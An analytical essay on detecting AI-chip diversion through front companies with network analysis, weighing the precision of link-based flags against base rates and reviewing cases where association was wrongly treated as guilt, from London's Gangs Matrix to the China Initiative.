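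Peters, Oetker and colleagues (2026), in *Network-based modeling of cocaine trafficking flows and displacement effects*, estimated the risk of interception without using seizures. Their network has 224 countries and territories and 11,268 land and sea links. They scored the risk of each link on features such as container traffic, corruption and proximity to cocaine production, then modeled cocaine moving from producers to consumers along the routes with the lowest total risk. They used known seizures only to check the results. In their model, cocaine moves along some links where police have seized little or nothing, and more inspections on one route shift some of the cocaine to others.

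Chip investigators have the same blind spot. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand dominate the chip cases partly because American officials have inspected sites there and journalists have obtained customs records. C4ADS has already found shipments from Vietnam and India, so an increase in cases involving those countries in 2027 would not necessarily mean the routes are new.

BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for shipments to five countries will make the effect of arrests even harder to isolate. It gives every ring that uses Malaysia or Thailand a reason to move, whether or not its members have heard of Operation Gatekeeper. An analyst could learn more by comparing rings that lost a member with rings that did not, under the same rules. The comparison would require a list of active rings, which investigators may have for a few cases but outsiders do not.

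### Working from an old map

The turnover in Montreal and Italy gives chip investigators a reason to date every tie. About 57 per cent of the people and three-quarters of the ties in a June 2009 diagram of the Cicala network would have dropped out of the police record over the next six months. Company networks probably change more slowly on paper, because a directorship stays on the register until somebody files a change. This makes an old diagram look more current than it is.

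The useful parts of an old network map are the people and things that somebody uses again, which in the cases above were a brother, a nephew, a supplier in Spain, a buyer's representative and an office address. A registered address is easy to change, but a supplier who will sell without asking questions, or a relative whom the organiser trusts with millions of dollars, may be impossible to replace quickly. A freight agent or source of money that reappears is therefore a better lead than a shared address, although company registers list addresses and usually not freight agents or sources of money.

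These examples are biased toward reuse. Researchers know about the nephew and the brother because somebody recognised them. A ring that replaced all its people and addresses at once would look new, so nobody would record it as a successor. Reuse is probably less common than the known cases make it seem.

How useful old cases are depends on what the investigator is trying to do. Someone looking for an unknown ring can use them to decide what a suspicious buyer looks like, but that description will be out of date if rings have adapted. A program trained on cases from 2023 to 2025 would tend to flag small, young exporters shipping to Malaysia and Singapore, and might miss a ring that now works through a long-established company in another country.

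An old map of a ring is most useful for tracing more of that same ring, and the best time to use it may be the months after an arrest or sanctions listing. The remaining members have to find a new buyer of record, reassure suppliers and arrange another way to move the goods, all of which requires contact with people they already know. Investigators can watch for new companies, orders or freight bookings by associates of the person they arrested. They are more likely to spot these if they recorded the ring's minor members during the original investigation.

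Proof of diversion depends on the facts at the time of the sale. If Megaspeed's owners change again next year, prosecutors would still need the records from 2023 to 2025 to show who controlled it when it bought its servers. An investigator who keeps only the latest version of a register may have overwritten that evidence.

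## How often link-based flags are right

Even with current and complete records, an investigator can end up with a list of mostly innocent companies, usually because only a small share of the companies screened are diverting chips.

### The arithmetic of a rare offence

Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 of 20,000 buyers of AI servers are front companies. A test based on shared directors and addresses flags 80 per cent of the fronts and 5 per cent of the 19,900 honest firms. It therefore flags 80 fronts and 995 honest firms, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged firms are fronts.

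| Hypothetical search | Firms examined | Fronts among them | Fronts flagged | Honest firms flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers, 5% false alarms | 20,000 | 100 | 80 | 995 | 7% |
| All buyers, 0.5% false alarms | 20,000 | 100 | 80 | About 100 | About 45% |
| Firms tied to a proven front, 5% false alarms | 100 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Cutting the false alarms to a tenth raises precision to about 45 per cent, even if the test finds no more fronts. If the original test instead found every front, its precision would rise to only 9 per cent. The base rate in the example is a guess, and a lower one would reduce precision. With 20 fronts among the 20,000 buyers, less than 2 per cent of the original test's flags would be right.

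The third row applies the original test to firms tied to a proven front. A flag is 16 times as common among fronts as among honest firms (80 per cent against 5), so it multiplies the odds that a company is a front by 16. Among all buyers, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 16 to 199. Among firms tied to a proven front, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to 16 to 4.

This favours extending a known ring over searching for an unknown one, but the 80 per cent is optimistic. These firms are in the group because they already share something with the proven front, so the test can't count that tie again. The test may also flag honest firms in the group more often than usual, since some will be the organiser's ordinary businesses or clients of the same accountant. If it flagged 25 per cent of them, it would flag 20 honest firms alongside the 16 fronts, and precision would fall to 44 per cent. The search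 also never examines the 80 fronts outside the group, and finds only 16 of the 100.

### Three million European companies

Real tests suggest that even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is hard to reach with ownership records alone. In *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues (2021) examined 3,064,089 companies in nine European countries. They scored each company from 1 to 5 on three signs of hidden ownership: an ownership chain longer than usual for the company's sector and size, owners in countries on tax or money-laundering blacklists, and trusts, foundations or similar bodies at the top of the chain. They then tested whether these scores, together with country and sector, could pick out companies on sanctions lists, including lists kept by BIS.

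Their basic statistical model flagged 83 per cent of the sanctioned companies and 13 per cent of the others. They measured its precision as 87 per cent on a sample in which half the companies were sanctioned. In the full data only 117 were, about one in 26,000. With the same error rates, the model would flag about 97 sanctioned companies and 392,000 others, so roughly one flag in 4,000 would be right. The researchers also tested the model on 2,677 companies that had faced enforcement measures or court filings. It flagged 68 per cent of these companies and 27 per cent of the rest, which works out at about one correct flag in 460.

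A bank using such a model would sort companies by score and check the highest first, where precision should be better. But the 83 per cent is probably too high. There were so few sanctioned companies that the researchers enlarged the group tenfold by drawing the same companies repeatedly, then set aside a fifth of the sample for testing. The test set contained 234 sanctioned entries drawn from 117 real companies, so the model had almost certainly trained on copies of the companies it was tested on.

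The lists of offenders were also uneven. In the United Kingdom, 51 per cent of the companies had at least one owner with an enforcement record, compared with about 1 per cent in the other eight countries combined. Jofre and colleagues suggest that Britain may have more offenders or that the commercial database may cover it better. Better coverage is much more plausible. The basic model did little better than chance on the British owners.

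Some of the scores also reflected national business customs. Nearly a quarter of the Dutch companies fell into the riskiest class for undisclosed owners, probably because Dutch businesses often hold their shares through a foundation called a *stichting*. A seller who applied one threshold to every country would flag many ordinary Dutch firms.

Jofre and colleagues accept many false alarms because they think missing a guilty company is much worse for society than flagging an innocent one. This is reasonable if a flag leads to a few extra questions, but harder to defend if the seller simply cancels the order, which harms an honest buyer.

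### Spreading suspicion from known names

Another approach starts with names already on a blacklist and follows their ties. Joaristi, Serra and Spezzano (2019), in *Detecting Suspicious Entities in Offshore Leaks Networks*, tested this on four sets of leaked offshore company records, including the Panama Papers. Their method resembles PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Each blacklisted name starts with a high suspicion score and every other name with a low one. Each name then passes part of its score along its ties, divided equally among them, so a tie to a name with two contacts counts for more than a tie to one with two hundred. Because ties have a direction, such as from an officer to a company, the method repeats the process with the directions reversed.

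To test the ranking, the researchers hid some blacklisted names and checked how high the method placed them. On three of the four leaks, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.69 and 0.85. This area is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen blacklisted name above a randomly chosen other name, so random ranking would score about 0.5.

*Validating Bad Entity Ranking in the Panama Papers via Open-source Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same group (Winiecki, Kappelman and colleagues), reports that about 576 of 708,000 people and companies matched a blacklist. The new method scored 0.85, compared with 0.82 for ordinary PageRank and 0.67 for simply counting ties. Most of the gain over counting ties therefore came from weighing them, and the researchers' own refinements added only a little.

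A score of 0.85 would be less useful to an investigator working down the list than it sounds. The group also plotted how quickly the ranking turned up blacklisted names and reported an area of 0.87 under the curve. The average hidden name therefore sat about 13 per cent of the way down, around 92,000th out of 708,000. Many names ranked far higher, and a few badly placed ones pull the average down, but nobody could read 92,000 files to reach the average one.

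Neither paper could measure precision, because a flagged name that isn't on a blacklist may belong to an honest client or to an offender nobody has caught. The researchers also matched names exactly, which misses variant spellings and can confuse people who share a name.

Winiecki and colleagues tried to check the unlisted names by hand. Starting from blacklisted companies accused of shipping fuel to the Syrian government, they searched for emails, photographs and social media posts. They found that looking for junior staff worked better than looking for bosses, because clerks take less care to hide what they do. One lead involved correspondence about registering a tugboat in Nigeria. The search supported the high ranking of four unlisted names.

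Those four are encouraging but don't give an error rate. The researchers picked cases near known offenders and followed whatever turned up, so they were likely to find other suspicious people. A random sample of, say, 100 unlisted names from the top of the ranking would have given a rough estimate of precision. The researchers acknowledge that their checks take too much labour to cover the whole ranking. Two construction and engineering companies they linked to the Syrian shipments don't appear in the Panama Papers, so no ranking of that data could have found them.

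### Inside a Norwegian bank

The best figures for precision come from DNB, Norway's largest bank. Johannessen and Jullum (2023), in *Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, built a network of about 5 million customers and outside accounts from one year of data. Most of its nearly 10 million ties were payments, and the rest linked people to companies they owned, ran or sat on the board of. Their graph neural network learns from each customer's details and those of the people and companies connected to them.

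The researchers hid the labels for 30 per cent of the individuals and had the model score them. They kept the true proportion of suspicious customers in the data, under 0.5 per cent of individuals, so the precision figures need no correction.

| Share of suspicious customers found (recall) | Precision of the best network model | Precision of a basic model given summaries of the network |
|---|---|---|
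| 1% | 67% | 62% |
| 5% | 58% | 36% |
| 10% | 51% | 29% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% |

These are good results for such a rare offence. At 10 per cent recall, half of the flags were right, and the full network model clearly beat the basic one. But finding half the suspicious customers would mean nine false flags for every correct one. At that point the model flagged no more than about 2 per cent of ordinary customers, a lower rate than in the first row of the hypothetical example. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.91, higher than for the offshore leaks, which shows that this measure is a poor guide to precision when offenders are rare.

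"Suspicious" customers here are those the bank had investigated, including those it cleared without reporting them to the authorities. Some of the flags counted as correct therefore point to innocent people. Customers whom the bank's existing system never noticed count as ordinary, though some may be launderers. Johannessen and Jullum suggest re-examining ordinary customers to whom the model gives high scores.

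The test is also weaker evidence about company records than it might seem. The researchers did not report how the model performed without payments, and a chip seller can't see its customers' bank transfers. Their network did not link people by shared address, phone number or family, though they thought all three links would be worth adding. They tested only individuals, because the bank knew of far fewer suspicious companies and the companies differed more from one another.

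More recent work has not filled that gap. *Bruk av grafbasert maskinlæring til deteksjon av hvitvasking* (Johannessen, 2026), a January talk on the DNB model, added XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, to the comparison. Ngô's (2025) master's thesis did classify companies, in sectors where money moves easily, and found that a network model outperformed the other methods. This supports using ties, but the best of several methods can still be wrong most of the time, as the bottom row for DNB shows.

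### Ties that nobody recorded

Link analysis can also be wrong about the ties themselves. In *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues (2016) tried to guess which ties the police had missed in Operation Oversize, the Italian drug case with wiretap, warrant and judgment files. In the wiretap network, 16,224 pairs of people had no recorded contact. When the police dropped a tie from the case as unimportant, the two people usually had few contacts in common. From this, the researchers reasoned that two people with many common contacts probably knew each other, even if no one had recorded a call.

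They predicted a tie wherever an unlinked pair shared at least three contacts. Court papers made 16 of the 17 predicted ties seem likely. In one case a dealer had told someone on the phone about another dealer's arrest, which suggests that the two dealers knew each other. Other predictions had weaker support, such as two men selling drugs in the same area and buying from the same wholesalers.

Sixteen out of 17 probably overstates the method's accuracy. The researchers knew which pairs the method had picked when they went back to the papers, and they did not check a comparable set of rejected pairs. Many pairs of dealers in the same province might have passed the same check. The researchers acknowledge that conclusive verification was impossible. The number of predictions also depended on the threshold they chose. Requiring two common contacts would have produced 100 predictions, while requiring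 four would have produced only three.

A second formula, which gives more weight to a shared contact who knows few other people, also made 17 predictions. Only five matched the first set, and the researchers could not confirm the other 12. One of those 12 linked two people whose only shared contact seemed to be a broker between two parts of the network. A broker has good reason to keep his contacts apart, so the predicted tie may never have existed. In a chip ring, the same formula could predict a tie between a reseller in Singapore and a buyer in Shenzhen who had never heard of each other.

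Betweenness was a poor guide to which ties police would discard in this study. The ties dropped between the wiretaps and the arrest warrant had an average betweenness of 301, compared with 249 for all ties, although the researchers had expected these ties to score low. Some calls that appeared to bridge two groups were one-off conversations about a debt or an arrest.

| Test | Known answers | Result | What the answers miss |
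|---|---|---|---|
| Jofre and colleagues, European companies | 117 sanctioned companies | Recall of 83%; precision about 0.02% at the real base rate | Offenders nobody has sanctioned |
| Winiecki and colleagues, Panama Papers | About 576 blacklisted names | Area under the ROC curve of 0.85; precision unknown | Unlisted offenders and people outside the leak |
| Johannessen and Jullum, DNB | The bank's own investigations | Precision of 51% at 10% recall, 10% at 50% recall | Launderers the bank never noticed; all companies |
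| Berlusconi and colleagues, Oversize | The researchers' reading of court papers | 16 of 17 predicted ties judged likely | Contacts that left no trace in the file |

### When the flag creates the answer

Testing becomes even harder once officials act on the flags. In 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence on a Strategic Subjects List, based partly on whom each person had been arrested with. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. CEBCP's *Individuals*, a summary by a crime policy research centre, rates the study as rigorous and records no evidence that the programme worked.

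The study measured the effect of being on the list, not the list's precision. The police may have listed the right people but not helped them. The arrests don't prove the list was accurate either, because officers may look harder at people on it. mathbabe's blog post *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016) objects that the police arrested people on their lists and then cited the share of arrested people who were listed as a sign of accuracy.

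The Entity List could cause the same problem for chips. If a software vendor tested its product against the list, the product would get credit for flagging Megaspeed's sister companies even if none of them had diverted a chip.

### What anyone has measured for chip buyers

Nobody, including sellers, software vendors and BIS, appears to have published an error rate for screening chip buyers. The closest substitute is a rating by Avellar and Grunewald, who rate the effectiveness of enhanced customer checks as "medium", meaning that the checks provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around them. The opponents they had in mind were well-resourced buyers linked to a state, commercial buyers using shell companies, and firms set up mainly to broker forbidden sales. They rate on-site inspections "high" and comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business "low".

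Avellar and Grunewald state that they based the ratings on their own judgement rather than empirical testing. The ratings are a sensible guide to which checks a determined ring could evade, but they don't show how many honest buyers a seller would flag, and those buyers make up most of the total in the hypothetical example.

One reason for the lack of figures is that few fronts are known. The prosecuted cases supply roughly ten, if the charges hold up. If a test flagged eight of ten known fronts, its estimated recall would be 80 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 97 per cent. The estimate also might not apply to rings that hide better, since prosecutors caught all ten.

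The false-alarm rate would be much easier to measure. A seller could run the link test on 600 buyers whose servers inspectors have counted and found in place. If it flagged none, the true rate would very probably be below 0.5 per cent, the level at which precision in the example reaches 45 per cent. The 600 would have to include young, small and foreign-owned firms, because testing well-known cloud companies alone would make the rate look far too low. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS may eventually need to accredit screening platforms and set minimum standards for their data and analysis. A published test of this kind could be one of those standards.

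### When two ties are one fact

An analyst with too many false flags will naturally require more ties. In the hypothetical example, suppose the first flag is a shared director and she now also requires a shared address. Each tie on its own applies to 80 per cent of fronts and 5 per cent of honest firms. If the two ties were independent, 64 fronts and about 50 honest firms would have both, and precision would rise from 7 to 56 per cent. A third independent tie with the same rates would raise it to 95 per cent.

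The ties in company records are seldom independent, because one agent often supplies both the nominee director and the office. Suppose 95 per cent of the flagged fronts and 90 per cent of the flagged honest firms also share an address. Requiring the second tie then removes only about 100 of the 995 honest firms, and precision stays at about 8 per cent. A mobile number from the same agent would add just as little. How much a new tie helps depends largely on how often it appears in honest firms that already have the first one.

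### A second kind of evidence

A clue with a different cause adds much more evidence. A formation agent can give 500 clients the same address, but it doesn't affect how many servers they import. One such clue is that a buyer has imported more chips than its data centres can power. A server with eight H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so a company that has imported 1,000 of these servers needs about 10 megawatts, before cooling. If its only site has a 2-megawatt connection, it can run about a fifth of them, leaving about 800 to be accounted for.

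Suppose 60 per cent of the fronts and 2 per cent of the honest firms have such a shortfall. An honest firm's missing servers may be in transit or waiting for a building. Of the firms already flagged for a shared director, 48 fronts and about 20 honest firms would also have a shortfall.

| Evidence required in the hypothetical example | Fronts left | Honest firms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
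| Shared director only | 80 | 995 | 7% |
| Shared director and an independent shared address | 64 | 50 | 56% |
| Shared director and an address from the same agent | 76 | About 896 | 8% |
| Shared director and imports beyond capacity | 48 | 20 | 71% |

Even these two clues are not fully independent. An honest new cloud company might buy an agent's package and also be waiting for its power supply. If 10 per cent of the flagged honest firms had a power shortfall, precision would drop to about 33 per cent, still far higher than another tie through the same agent would give.

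Tax investigators already combine evidence in this way. *TaxThemis* (2020), a program for tax officers, finds groups of related companies and keeps only those with invoices for trades between members. It can also limit how far it follows ownership chains, because a few investors with stakes in many large corporations would otherwise link unrelated firms into one enormous group.

Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector doesn't need a list of serial numbers to notice that chips are missing. If a site plainly doesn't or couldn't hold as many chips as it should, a violation has probably occurred and the case deserves further investigation. Physical evidence can also be faked, as it allegedly was with dummy servers in the Super Micro case, so they recommend that inspectors check that the machines work and look for tampered labels.

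Requiring both clues cuts the number of fronts the search finds from 80 of the 100 to 48. The search would miss any ring that buys through a genuine data centre with room to spare. It would also miss a company with an enormous capacity shortfall but no suspicious ties, which an investigator should look at. The capacity check alone, applied to all 20,000 buyers, would flag 60 fronts and 398 honest firms, a precision of 13 per cent. Letting each clue raise or lower a company's place in the queue is better than requiring a fixed set of clues.

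The order of the checks also affects the workload. Inspecting all 1,075 firms flagged for a shared director would strain an agency as small as BIS. Staff could first compare the firms' import records with the power supply at their declared sites, which they can do from their desks. In the example, this would leave 68 places to visit.

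## When association is mistaken for guilt

About 20 of those 68 firms would be honest, and an inspector's visit might take up a day of somebody's time at each. The harm is much greater when officials or sellers skip the visit and treat the flag itself as a finding of guilt. Courts and regulators have examined several lists used this way, the longest-running of them in London.

### A police list of gang members

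The Metropolitan Police began its Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, the year after the London riots. Officers scored people for violence, weapons offences and intelligence about gangs, and graded each one red, amber or green. They were supposed to add someone only if reliable intelligence from more than one source confirmed that the person belonged to a gang. This test is stricter than relying on one shared address, but two sources can repeat the same rumour. The list also included people the police thought likely to become victims.

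In a critical report published in May 2018, Amnesty International found that 78 per cent of the 3,806 people on the list in October 2017 were black. By police figures, black people made up 27 per cent of those responsible for serious youth violence. About 40 per cent of the people listed had a harm score of zero. Amnesty also reported that officers treated sharing gang-related music videos online as a sign of membership.

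The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation after Amnesty raised concerns. In *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, the ICO found that the police had a valid reason for keeping a database but used it unlawfully, because they did not properly separate victims from offenders and shared the data too widely. Local Government Lawyer summed up the findings as "multiple and serious breaches" of data protection law. The Independent reported that the regulator gave the police six months to reform but did not order them to stop collecting the information.

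In January 2017 an employee of Newham council, in east London, emailed an unredacted version of the list, with 203 names, to 44 people. Later that year rival gang members were sharing photographs of it. The ICO fined the council £145,000 in 2019 but could not show that the leak had caused any of the violence that followed.

The campaign group Liberty took the police to court on behalf of a musician, Awate Suleiman, and the organisation UNJUST UK. The police settled in November 2022, days before the hearing, and conceded that they had operated the Gangs Matrix unlawfully and breached the right to private and family life. In Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022), its lawyer Lana Adamou said officers had added people "simply because of who their friends are, where they live", or because they were victims of crime. Their details could then reach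 schools, housing providers and the Home Office. Suleiman spent more than 30 months asking whether he was on the list, and had to sue to learn that he was not.

The Metropolitan Police removed more than 1,100 people, or 65 per cent of those listed, from its Gangs Violence Matrix, according to its *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022). The figure is not an error rate, because those removed had the lowest grade and some may have belonged to gangs without being violent. Still, the police evidently thought they did not need to keep about two-thirds of the names.

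The police also defended the list as effective. Among 7,000 listed people, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before the listing and fell sharply afterwards. But officers tend to list people when their offending is at its worst, and many would have offended less anyway. A comparison with similar people who were not listed, like the one in Chicago, would be much better evidence.

The Matrix closed on 13 February 2024. The police kept its data for one more year, only to answer people who asked what it held about them, and then planned to destroy it. Destroying the data protects those people, but it also means nobody can count the mistakes later. In Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024), the claimants predicted that the replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, would discriminate in the same way.

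The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) show 1,632 people on the new list in July 2026. Officers had added 770 and dropped 710 in four months, so nearly half of the names were new. About 45 per cent of those listed described themselves as black, while officers recorded 62 per cent as black. The police publish these figures regularly, which is an improvement, but the figures do not include the number of people listed by mistake.

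### A car buyer and a sanctions list

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. His credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, carried an alert that his name might match one on the Treasury's sanctions list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a terrorist list and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car.

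The company already knew about the problem. In 2010 an appeals court had upheld a verdict against it in the case of Sandra Cortez, whom it had matched with a Colombian woman who had a similar name and was 27 years younger. Comparing dates of birth would have ruled out that match, as it would many of the false matches among people called Wang Wei.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had such alerts in their files during seven months of 2011, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false alerts in federal court. It found that the others had not been harmed enough, because nobody else had seen the alerts in their files.

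He could sue because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and to show people their files. No comparable American statute protects a company that a screening vendor wrongly connects to a diverter, so companies have less legal protection against false matches than consumers do.

### Chinese companies in American courts

On 14 January 2021 the US Defense Department named the phone maker Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. Xiaomi sued, and on 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the designation in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*.

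The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award for entrepreneurs given to its founder, Lei Jun. Judge Contreras noted that both technologies were becoming ordinary in consumer electronics and that some 500 entrepreneurs had received the award. The ruling also depended on the meaning of "affiliated", because the law covered companies affiliated with the Chinese military. Contreras read the word to require effective control or common ownership, so a looser association was not enough.

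By then the listing had already cut Xiaomi's share price by almost 10 per cent and lost it contracts abroad, according to TechSpot's *Xiaomi granted reprieve against investment ban*. The law firm Wiley's alert *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021) reports that the department agreed on 11 May to take the company off the list. The episode lasted 117 days, which is quick for a dispute of this kind.

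Companies that sued later have had a harder time, partly because Congress replaced the old law with a wider one that also covers contributors to China's defence industry. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, lost in the district court in 2025. On 14 August 2026 an appeals court ordered the district court to reconsider because it had relied only on the unclassified record, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026). Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* adds that the appeal judges found no publicly stated rationale for the decision. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that DJI stays on the list while a judge reads the classified evidence for the first time. DJI is not allowed to see that evidence, which makes it hard to rebut.

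The lidar maker Hesai, which the department listed in January 2024, also lost in court in 2025 and won a partial reversal four days after DJI. *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*, a report by 肖 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai, covers the ruling. Hesai remains on the list for now, but the department must show the company all the unclassified material and give it enough time to reply before making a new final decision. Another company on the list, WuXi AppTec, won an injunction on 7 August.

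None of this helps a chip buyer much, because the list that matters most to it is the Entity List, where the courts have been far less willing to intervene. In 2020 BIS listed a subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, over forced labour in Xinjiang. Esquel sued, and in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) an appeals court refused to suspend the listing. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so Esquel had to argue that officials had clearly overstepped their powers, and the judges thought it unlikely to succeed. Xiaomi won by showing that the evidence was thin, but a company on the Entity List can generally make that argument only to BIS, not to a judge.

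### What the export rules make of a tie

American export rules attach different consequences to different ties. The mildest consequence is a red flag, which a good explanation can resolve. Sharing an address with a company on the Entity List raises one.

BIS is stricter about the eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List, where the licence requirement covers every user. Suppose a formation agent has 500 clients at one of them and 50 are fronts. The listing stops all 50 but also burdens the other 450 companies, some of which may learn of it only when a supplier turns down an order.

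Ownership has the strongest effect. Until September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not extend to a legally separate foreign subsidiary unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. The agency complained that listed companies could create new companies abroad and that it had to keep publishing rules to catch up. It responded with the Affiliates Rule, which covers any company at least half owned by listed parties. Following long-standing Treasury practice on sanctions, the rule adds up the stakes of different listed owners and traces them through intermediate companies (Federal Register, 2025).

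The arithmetic produces some odd results. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a buyer and another owns 25 per cent, the buyer is covered, even if the two owners are unconnected. If a listed company owns half of A, and A owns half of B, then B is covered as well, although the listed company's indirect share of B is only a quarter. But if the listed company owns 49 per cent of A, and A owns all of B, neither A nor B is covered.

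BIS tried to deal with cases just under the ownership threshold by treating a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or other significant ties such as overlapping boards, as a red flag that calls for more checking. Inspur's reported 33 per cent stake in Aivres, a supplier to Megaspeed, would be such a red flag. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the rule also added "Red Flag 29", which requires a seller to settle any uncertainty about ownership before going ahead. A seller who can't must apply for a licence or find an exception that covers the sale.

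These distinctions seem sensible, since control is closer to what the law targets than a shared director is. But liability under the rule is strict, so a seller who checks carefully and still gets the percentage wrong has broken it. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that nobody can comply without tracing a foreign customer up to its ultimate owners. The registers in Hong Kong, Singapore and Delaware do not disclose those owners, so sellers with opaque customers are likely to take the safest course and refuse the order. A rule that officially requires more questions can then work as a ban on companies whose paperwork is hard to follow.

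The rule was in force for only six weeks before its year-long suspension, which was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved that date to 10 January 2027, without considering the public comments on the rule. The suspension also covers Red Flag 29, but the older duty to resolve red flags still applies. Sellers of AI servers have to trace ownership anyway under the chip rule of 19 November.

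### The case for acting early

The argument for acting on ties alone is that front companies are cheap to set up and proof is slow to gather. The charges against Greg Lui came two to three years after the exports they describe, and BIS listed Megaspeed 26 months after a BIS official found hardware there still in boxes. Nobody is going to bring back a server once it reaches Shanghai, but an honest buyer whose order is held up for a month can usually still get its servers.

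A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged company is a front, *H* the harm prevented by stopping a real front, and *C* the harm done by treating an honest company the same way. Acting does more good than harm if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If a few extra questions do an honest company a hundredth of the harm that a diverted order does to the public, they are worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1 per cent. If listing an honest company does as much harm as a diverted order, *p* has to be above 50 per cent. The hypothetical search in which 7 per cent of flagged firms were fronts would therefore justify questions but fall far short of justifying a listing. Nobody knows the true values of *C* and *H*, and people who think a government should never knowingly punish the innocent will not accept this calculation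 for the harsher steps. It still shows why the same tie can be enough evidence for one step and far too little for another.

One argument against acting on ties is that the probability of guilt, *p*, is usually low, since honest firms share agents, directors and relatives all the time. Another is that the errors fall unevenly. Common Chinese names produce more false matches, and a search for ties to China will keep turning up people of Chinese descent.

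A director's Chinese surname is close to useless as evidence of chip diversion in the places where sellers would look for it. Roughly three-quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnic Chinese. Suppose that 95 per cent of front companies there have a director with a Chinese surname, and so do 74 per cent of honest firms. If one firm in 200 is a front, learning that a firm has such a director raises the chance that it is a front from 0.5 to about 0.64 per cent. A seller who treated the surname as grounds for suspicion would suspect most of the country's honest firms.

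The export rules refer to where a company or its parent is headquartered. A director's ancestry or cousin in Shenzhen does not establish that location. Lawful Chinese ownership, which some of Nvidia's customers in California have, is not evidence that a company has diverted chips.

### What happened in the China Initiative

The US Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, and ties to China drew its investigators' attention. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, of whom 88 per cent were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though that share is lower than the real success rate because many of the others were abroad or awaiting trial. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge of economic espionage. Many of the rest concerned academics accused of hiding links to Chinese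 institutions on forms.

Several of those cases failed. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of leaving Chinese affiliations out of a grant application, but dropped the charges in January 2022 after concluding that they could not prove them. Anming Hu, at the University of Tennessee, spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job before a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The affiliations in such cases were mostly real, but the government couldn't show that they amounted to a crime.

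A 2018 study by the law professor Andrew Kim examined prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. About one in five defendants of Asian heritage was never proved guilty of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. Kim inferred heritage from names and had a fairly small sample, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The difference is consistent with investigators needing less evidence to charge Asian defendants, but those cases may also have been harder to prove.

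The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no sign that bias had driven the cases. But he accepted that grouping them had encouraged a harmful perception that the department treated people with "racial, ethnic, or familial ties to China" differently. An analyst who searches company records for kinship is also looking for familial ties.

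The initiative's record-keeping was also poor. After MIT Technology Review asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its online list, including some whose cases had failed. A success rate calculated from the edited list would have been inflated.

### Evidence for each step

A tie can justify opening an inquiry but is not enough to decide its outcome. The table sets out a reasonable scale for chip buyers, based on current American legal requirements and the error figures.

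| Step | Evidence that could justify it | Are ties alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | One unexplained tie, or an order that does not fit the buyer's business | Yes, if the seller asks everyone with the same tie |
| Holding a shipment | A red flag that the buyer has failed to explain, or a tie together with a mismatch in goods, money or power supply | For a short, fixed time |
| Listing a company | Specific facts about its conduct, or documents showing that a listed party owns or controls it | Only ownership or control |
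| Prosecuting | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that controlled goods went where the rules forbid, and that the accused acted wilfully | No |

The seller should ask every buyer with the same tie the same questions. If only buyers with Chinese names have to explain a nominee director, the seller is profiling them.

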